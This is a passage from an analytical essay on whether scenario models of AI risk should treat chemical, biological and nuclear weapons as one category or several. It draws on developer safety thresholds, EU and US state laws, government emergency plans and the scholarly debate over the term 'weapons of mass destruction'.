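Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the average harm from a success. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker passes every stage, so P is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If AI raises the chance of passing a planning stage from 50 to 100 percent, P doubles. But if the chance of passing a later physical stage is 1 percent, P still can't exceed 1 percent.

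Some stages can be passed by more than one route, which makes passing them more likely than it would be by any single route. If an attacker could try two independent routes with a 10 percent chance each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. A model that includes only one of these routes would understate the risk.

The same reasoning suggests that a merged category can mislead, because better advice from AI would raise P much less for a nuclear weapon, whose material is very hard to obtain, than for a weapon whose main obstacle is knowledge. Anterola and colleagues don't make this comparison. The thresholds they analyse mention chemical weapons, but their scenarios concern only biological ones, and even for those they found too little evidence to set a number.

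A cybersecurity example shows what can happen when a company has no threshold for a danger. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold and so required no action. Anthropic limited access to the model anyway. Neither company has set a test result for nuclear weapons that would oblige it to act, although OpenAI says it would consult the US government if it found a dangerous capability.

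### Laws that name all four weapons together

Companies can voluntarily use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework lists the same four. The CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents", so it could include a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory. Signatories must also develop scenarios for each risk, so they can treat a chemical and a nuclear attack separately within the CBRN entry.

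California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

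New York's RAISE Act also treats the four weapon categories as one kind of risk. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and Anterola and colleagues describe both laws as using a threshold of more than 50. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

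These rules require companies to assess and report risks, and regulators can fine those that fail to comply. They do not settle who must compensate the victims of an attack. Grouping the weapons together works well for this purpose. If an AI system helped someone make a toxin, a court would not need to decide whether it was a chemical or a biological weapon, because either would be enough.

Although the legal definitions include nuclear weapons, they also leave out much of the nuclear danger. SB 53 covers models that help someone create or release a weapon, and it excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. If the US armed forces lawfully used a model to interpret warning data and it misclassified an exercise as an attack, the resulting war would probably fall outside the law's definition. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security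 purposes. Legislators had reasons for these limits, since a state such as California has little say over national defence, but an analyst who adopted them would leave out the main route by which AI could lead to nuclear war.

The laws also set a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. An attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic in California but fall far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to get companies to report risks early, but in a scenario model it would put a local attack and the collapse of civilisation in the same state.

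### Emergency plans in the United States and the UK

In the mid-2000s the US Homeland Security Council drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to help agencies work out what they would need in an emergency. Ten involved terrorist attacks with CBRN weapons: four chemical, four biological, one nuclear and one radiological. Two more covered terrorism by conventional bombing and cyberattack, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

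Separate scenarios suit this purpose because different attacks require different responses. Chemical casualties may need decontamination within minutes, whereas victims of a contagious disease may need isolation for weeks. Planners even wrote separate scenarios for different biological attacks, including one on livestock that called for vets more than hospitals. But they found 15 plans unwieldy and later sorted the scenarios into eight sets. All the biological attacks went into one set and all the chemical attacks into another, while nuclear and radiological attacks each had their own.

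In the nuclear scenario, terrorists set off a device in an American city. The list had no scenario for a nuclear exchange between states, which would overwhelm the kind of response these agencies were planning. In 2011 a new presidential directive replaced the one behind this system, so the list is now mainly a historical example.

The 2025 edition of the UK government's National Risk Register divides deliberate CBRN attacks into smaller-scale, medium-scale and larger-scale attacks. The public version does not have a separate entry for each weapon. Size may matter more than the type of weapon when a government is planning how many ambulances or how much central coordination it would need. The government also has a reason to withhold details that could help an attacker.

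The register lists pandemics, accidental releases from laboratories, industrial chemical accidents and civil nuclear accidents separately from attacks. It also has an entry for a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK, so unlike most of the groupings described here, it covers an unintended nuclear exchange, at least between other countries.

The register assesses malicious risks over two years and most other risks over five years. So an analyst would have to convert its ratings to a common period before using them in a model, as with the annual and 20-year forecasts.

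### What happens when an analyst borrows a grouping

The table applies four of these groupings to the same events.

| Grouping | Purpose | Terrorists release a contagious disease with AI help | Terrorists carry out a chemical attack with AI help | A false alarm starts a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Testing models | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical | No category |
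| California's SB 53 | Setting developers' duties | CBRN assistance | CBRN assistance | Probably outside the law |
| US planning scenarios | Preparing a response | Biological | Chemical | No scenario |
| UK risk register | Ranking emergencies | CBRN attack, by size | CBRN attack, by size | Nuclear miscalculation, if the UK is not involved |

A scenario model that used OpenAI's grouping would omit nuclear weapons because a company can't easily test for them. But scenario analysis is useful because it can cover dangers that nobody can test. OpenAI's framework also requires a risk to be new compared with 2021. That rule is sensible for deciding what a new AI model adds, but it could exclude nuclear war, which was already possible in 2021 and which AI could still make more likely.

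The developers' thresholds describe what an AI model can do, so a model can reach CB-1 without anyone carrying out an attack. In a scenario model, these thresholds belong in the dimension for AI capability, with states such as "below CB-1", "CB-1" and "CB-2". The analyst could then use the pairwise check to decide which attacks are possible at each level. But each threshold combines a type of attacker with a type of weapon. CB-1 covers a person with basic training and a known weapon, while CB-2 covers the work of rare experts and a novel weapon. An expert team that uses AI to make a known weapon more quickly fits neither description well. If that future matters to the analysis, the analyst needs to treat the attacker's skill and the weapon's novelty as separate questions.

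## Whether to use one weapons dimension or several

Companies, legislators and emergency planners group the weapons to suit a particular task, so an analyst who maps AI futures can't simply copy their groupings. The analyst has four main options: one dimension for all the weapons, one for each kind, one for nuclear weapons and another for chemical and biological weapons together, or no weapons dimension. Long before AI was involved, security scholars had a similar argument about whether these weapons should share a name.

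### The dispute over the collective term

Panofsky, a physicist and former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, compared nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in *Dismantling the Concept of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998). He found large differences in their destructive power, the possibility of defence against them, their military uses and their legal status. He considered it misleading to count chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction, and suggested the term "weapons of terror" instead.

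He compares how well defences must work against different weapons. In the Second World War, British air defences shot down about one in ten attacking aircraft. That was enough to wear the attackers down, because only about a third of a unit would be left after ten raids (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). London was badly damaged but survived, whereas one large nuclear warhead would have destroyed most of it. A nuclear defence therefore has to stop nearly everything, while masks and protective clothing can save many people from a chemical or biological attack.

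The legal comparison was easier to dispute. Panofsky wrote that treaties banned the possession of biological and chemical weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers could lawfully keep nuclear weapons and use them in some circumstances. *The 1996 ICJ Opinion and the Legality of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 letter to the editor of Arms Control Today, objected that the International Court of Justice had found the use or threat of nuclear weapons generally illegal, with only a possible exception for a state whose survival was at stake. This objection concerned use and left the difference in the rules on possession in place.

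In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dropped the term "weapons of mass destruction" from *Deadly Arsenals*, its latest book on the spread of these weapons. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of “WMD”*, explained that the phrase "confuses officials, befuddles the public" and justifies policies that more accurate assessments would not support.

*Farewell to WMD* (Enemark 2011) discusses the 2003 invasion of Iraq at more length than any other example. American officials spoke of a single WMD threat. According to a Carnegie report that Enemark cites, this combined the high likelihood that Iraq had chemical weapons, which were a minor danger, with the complete lack of evidence that it had nuclear weapons, which would have been a far greater one. To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of having chemical weapons that could kill 1,000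 people, and a 1 percent chance of having a nuclear weapon that could kill 100,000. If it would use whatever it has, the expected number of deaths is 900 + 1,000 = 1,900. Someone told only that the state has about a 90 percent chance of having WMD, and that WMD can kill 100,000 people, would expect 90,000 deaths. Readers of a scenario model with one weapons dimension could make the same mistake.

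Enemark goes further than Panofsky and argues that only nuclear weapons are certain to cause mass destruction. He notes that only 2 to 3 percent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, while one night of conventional firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in 1945. He also thinks a biological attack is highly unlikely to do as much harm as a nuclear one. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a biological attack on Washington in ideal conditions could kill up to three million people, compared with 1.9 million for a one-megaton bomb, but Enemark points out that the office itself called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary".

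He is right to distrust that estimate, but his own low expectation isn't much better supported. Several of the obstacles he lists, such as the weather, matter much less if the disease is contagious. He also wrote long before AI systems could answer expert questions about virology. His argument that the three types of weapon differ still holds, but his ranking of biological weapons should be checked before it goes into a model.

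Seth Carus of the US National Defense University found more than 40 definitions of WMD, which Enemark sorts into five main types. The narrowest covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the broadest covers almost any means of mass killing or disruption, including cyberattacks. Carus still thought it was probably too late to abandon the term, because Americans use it constantly and several treaties contain it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit without defining the term. Carus argues that the negotiators relied on the UN's 1948 definition. Enemark would replace the phrase with "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons", which he says would make such treaties clearer. It would also narrow them, since the 1948 definition includes radioactive weapons and future weapons of comparable effect.

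Another defence of the term is ethical. The just war tradition forbids soldiers from deliberately targeting civilians, and the philosopher Tony Coady argues that weapons of mass destruction violate this principle by their nature, while conventional bombs need not. Enemark replies that people abhor poison and disease because of how they kill, and would still abhor them without the term. Coady's point has less force for a scenario analyst than for a moral philosopher, because two equally indiscriminate weapons can have quite different causes and effects.

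In *The Long Goodbye*, Bentley (2012) disputes that "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) has one fixed meaning, and asks how anyone would persuade politicians to give up a concept so useful to them. In *The Unfinished Business of Abandoning WMD*, Enemark (2012) replies that politics can't give a word just any meaning and that academics should help to retire the term.

Bentley's question matters for scenarios because governments act on the merged category of WMD. Most countries have given up chemical and biological weapons, so they can't answer an attack with the same kind of weapon. A nuclear power that calls all three kinds WMD can present a nuclear strike as a response in kind. In 2004, Syria's president said his country would destroy its chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal, a bargain that is plausible only if the weapons are equivalent. An analyst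 who avoids the term may still need to model what governments do because of it.

### One merged dimension

Chin puts these weapons in one category, as do Saeri and colleagues, but neither argues that a scenario model should have only one weapons dimension. The obvious argument for a single dimension is that readers of a broad map mainly want to know which futures involve mass death, and a yes-or-no dimension can show this with the fewest extra judgements. It also avoids disputes over how to classify toxins or an attack with two kinds of weapon.

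Another argument for a single dimension is that AI might contribute to a weapon nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with new medicines. A regulator who worries that a drug might damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to find out how often it happens. With advanced AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong. A model with separate entries for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has no place for an unforeseen weapon, but a single dimension defined as "a weapon kills more than a million people" could include it.

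The main objection to a merged dimension is that it hides how the deaths come about. In the earlier worked example, the chance that someone uses at least one weapon stayed at 6.88 percent even though a biological attack had made nuclear use much more likely. An analyst who merges the weapons could still find the futures with mass death first and then describe the weapons in each, much as Google DeepMind studies separate scenarios within its CBRN category. This is reasonable for a handful of scenarios, but the analyst would have to repeat the consistency check after adding the descriptions. The first check treats the merged category as compatible with a state of AI if any one of its weapons is, so a weapon described later might not fit that future.

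### Three separate dimensions

Panofsky and Enemark were writing about security policy, but their comparisons support a separate dimension for each kind of weapon. Carpenter and colleagues also conclude from their model that analysing several categories of risk in parallel is valuable.

Much of the evidence, such as the laboratory trial and the crisis games, comes from studies of one kind of weapon at a time. If each kind of weapon has its own dimension, an analyst can revise the judgements about one after a new study without changing the rest. Separate dimensions also allow the model to include two kinds of weapon in the same future. The extra judgements add less than a third to the work of the pairwise check.

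It is also easier to merge dimensions later than to split them. An analyst can quickly combine separate judgements of chemical and biological attacks, but if the group has judged only "weapons of mass destruction", someone has to reconvene the group to ask which weapon each member had in mind.

Critics can object that the three categories come from treaties and don't match the differences that matter in a scenario. For example, the anthrax letters and an engineered pandemic would both fall under the biological dimension. The analyst can address this by adding states, such as "contagious" and "not contagious" for a biological attack. The chemical dimension might also add very little to the analysis, since chemical attacks rarely change the course of world events and hardly anyone has tested how much AI helps with them. The check will show whether this dimension constrains any other, and the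 analyst can drop it if it doesn't.

### Nuclear weapons apart from the other two

Among the scenario studies, Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to this position because they separate biological and chemical misuse from military escalation. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but have no thresholds for nuclear weapons.

The case for separating nuclear weapons from chemical and biological ones is that AI affects chemical and biological weapons mainly by spreading knowledge, and nuclear weapons mainly by changing how states that already have them make decisions. Panofsky drew a similar contrast in 1998, though he wasn't discussing AI. He thought terrorists might well use chemical and biological weapons, because the science was widely known and most of the ingredients had civilian uses. A nuclear weapon required infrastructure that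 a group could hardly build in secret without a state's help.

Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which began in 2003, agreed to intercept shipments of all WMD and related materials, without treating biological weapons differently from nuclear ones. Enemark argues that this suits nuclear material but does little about biological weapons, because almost all the organisms occur in nature and in many laboratories, and are moved in amounts too small to track. In his account, biological weapons spread mostly through the knowledge of individual scientists. If he is right, AI could weaken the main barrier to a biological weapon by supplying that knowledge, but not the main barrier to a nuclear one, which is obtaining the material.

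But knowledge may not be the main barrier even in biology. Bajema and Zarka stress the physical work involved, and most of the beginners in the laboratory trial failed with or without AI. Grouping chemical weapons with biological ones is also awkward, because chemical weapons are never contagious. Enemark contrasts nuclear with biological weapons on this point, and would not merge biological with chemical weapons either.

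A defender of the division needs to claim only that AI affects both kinds of weapon through the same other dimensions, such as what the systems can do and who can use them, not that knowledge is enough to make a weapon. This reply works well for small groups but less well for a government with its own weapons scientists, which would gain little from public access to AI. The two kinds of weapon also still differ in the harm they cause, so the merged category needs its own severity states.

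### No weapons dimension

An analyst could instead leave weapons out of the dimensions and sort scenarios by who acts, whether they intend the harm, how it spreads and how large it becomes. Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios varied about as much within a threat class as between classes, which gives this option some support. However, their evidence is thin, and they still kept a class for biology.

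*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. The aim is to find what different catastrophes have in common, because one measure might then help against several. For example, a nuclear war and a huge volcanic eruption could both darken the sky and ruin harvests, so research on growing food without much sunlight would be useful after either. A list of weapons would not show this overlap because it would leave out volcanoes.

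Other researchers divide the path to human extinction into phases at which people could still stop it. People might prevent the catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or make sure some survivors can recover. The same weapon can need different treatment in each phase, and different weapons can need the same treatment.

The table applies the four questions to events from earlier examples.

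| Event | Actor | Intended harm? | How the harm spreads | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway attack | Group | Yes | Stays local | Under 1,000 |
| Anthrax letters | Individual | Yes | Stays local | Under 1,000 |
| Terrorists release an engineered contagious disease | Group | Yes | From person to person | Possibly over 1 billion |
| A contagious pathogen escapes from a weapons laboratory | State | No | From person to person | Possibly over 1 billion |
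| A false alarm starts a large nuclear war | States | Only in response to the error | Through fallout, climate and food supply | Possibly over 1 billion |

The subway attack and the anthrax letters look almost the same here, although one was chemical and the other biological. The two contagious diseases differ only in who caused them and whether they did so deliberately, and a government trying to prevent another would want to know both.

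Sorting this way can take more work than using a weapons dimension. Four kinds of actor, two answers on intent, three ways of spreading and the six severity states used earlier give 4 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 144 combinations, compared with eight for three yes-or-no weapons dimensions. A defender of this approach can reply that a good model of AI risk needs questions about actors and intent anyway, to cover cyberattacks and loss of control, so only spread and severity are new.

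The more serious objection is that people who use the scenarios need to know what the weapon is. A health ministry, for example, can't tell which medicines to stock from "intended, local, under 1,000 deaths". The analyst can label each finished scenario with its weapon, so that readers can search for every biological case. However, the check doesn't cover these labels, so someone has to confirm that the weapon is possible in that scenario.

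### A test for merging two categories

None of these writers offers a rule for choosing among the options, but one follows from what people do with a scenario model. They use it to rule out impossible futures, compare the harm, trace consequences and choose what to do. An analyst can therefore merge two categories without loss if they have:

1. the same consistency judgements with every state of every other dimension
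2. the same range of severity
3. the same links to other events
4. the same recommended response.

In symbols, the first condition is m(A, s) = m(B, s) for every state s outside the weapons dimension, where m is the mark (impossible, doubtful or possible) that the group gives to a pair. If the marks differ, the merged category must take the more permissive one. The model could then no longer exclude AI-dependent biological attacks from futures with weak AI, because "weapon used" would also cover nuclear use, which is possible in those futures.

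No two kinds of weapon are identical, so the analyst has to ask whether a difference would change an answer that someone wants from the model. That depends on whether the model is for a broad map of AI futures or a government plan for responding to an attack. The map's dimensions might include the pace of AI progress, control of the best systems, public access, armed forces' reliance on AI and cooperation between states. The plan's might include how soon anyone notices the attack, how many places it affects, and whether hospitals and transport still work.

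| Condition | Chemical and biological, map | Chemical and biological, plan | Biological and nuclear, map | Biological and nuclear, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency judgements | Nearly the same | Different | Different | Different |
| Severity range | Different at the top | Different at the top | Similar | Similar |
| Links to other events | Mostly the same | Different | Different | Different |
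| Recommended response | Mostly the same | Different | Different | Different at first |
| Result | Merge, but record severity | Separate | Separate | Separate, except for long-term survival |

These are judgements, and a group of specialists could reasonably change some of the entries.

### Chemical and biological weapons

On the broad map, a group would probably give AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks almost the same marks. Wide public access to AI makes either kind of attack by a small group easier to imagine, and no level of military reliance on AI rules either out. The marks for chemistry would be less certain because the evidence for biology is much better. The marks would differ more if the map had a dimension specific to biology, such as how well AI systems can design organisms.

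Chemical and biological weapons fail the severity condition, but merging them loses little information. Chemical attacks fall in the lower part of the range for biological ones, so the merged category has the same range as biological weapons alone. The only information lost is that a chemical attack is very unlikely to reach the top of that range. An analyst looking at futures with 100 million deaths would find "chemical or biological attack" and would have to know that this almost certainly means a disease.

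Several nuclear doctrines treat chemical and biological attacks alike, so the link to nuclear retaliation is similar for both. The main exception is that people can mistake a natural outbreak for a biological attack. If false accusations are important to the map, the two categories should stay separate. The policies a broad map can recommend, such as restricting dangerous capabilities and detecting malicious users, apply to both kinds of weapon.

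The analyst would lose less by instead grouping chemical attacks with non-contagious biological ones and putting contagious diseases in a separate category. Even this division is imperfect, because the 1993 estimate of up to three million deaths was for a non-contagious disease.

For the response plan, merging chemical and biological weapons into one dimension would be a mistake. A nerve agent attack on a crowded station would almost certainly be noticed within a week, but it is normal for a biological attack to go unnoticed that long. Enemark describes how members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars in 1984, making 751 people ill. Investigators didn't connect the outbreak to the group for more than a year. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attacks in Japan also stayed unknown until its members went on trial.

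Chemical and biological attacks also involve different responders. Military units trained for WMD can detect a chemical agent, decontaminate victims and treat them. After an unannounced biological attack, the first responders would probably be doctors and nurses who notice an unusual illness. Masks can help against both, as Panofsky noted, but people have to know they need them. A planner who treats "chemical or biological" as a single entry could buy decontamination equipment and wrongly conclude that the country was ready for an epidemic.

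### Biological and nuclear weapons

Biological and nuclear weapons could each kill no one or, in the worst published cases, a large share of humanity. An analyst who sorted futures only by the number of deaths would therefore have no reason to separate the two.

The other three conditions for using a single weapons dimension are not met on the map of AI futures. Public access to capable AI matters mostly for biological attacks, while armed forces' reliance on AI matters mostly for nuclear ones. A biological attack is also more likely to lead to a nuclear strike than the reverse. The policies for reducing the two risks have little in common, since limits on public AI systems would not give a president more time to check a warning of nuclear attack.

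A response plan also has to treat chemical, biological and nuclear weapons separately, at least for the first days and weeks. A nuclear strike can destroy the hospitals, roads and power lines that a response depends on. An epidemic leaves this infrastructure intact but makes the staff ill. The condition "all hospitals in the city are working" is therefore compatible with the early days of a biological attack, but hardly with a nuclear explosion in the city centre.

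Some measures help in both cases. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. When the team counted only measures that could decisively stop a crisis, institutional mobilisation qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use rose to 32 percent. The study had no nuclear scenarios and its numbers are only illustrative, but it is plausible that for weapons, too, coordination is useful almost everywhere while the decisive measures depend on the particular danger.

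The longer the disruption lasts, the more the two plans overlap. Months after a large nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic, a surviving government would need food, clean water, communications and people to keep essential services running. An official planning food reserves would need to know how long harvests or trade might fail, and could reasonably put both disasters in one category.
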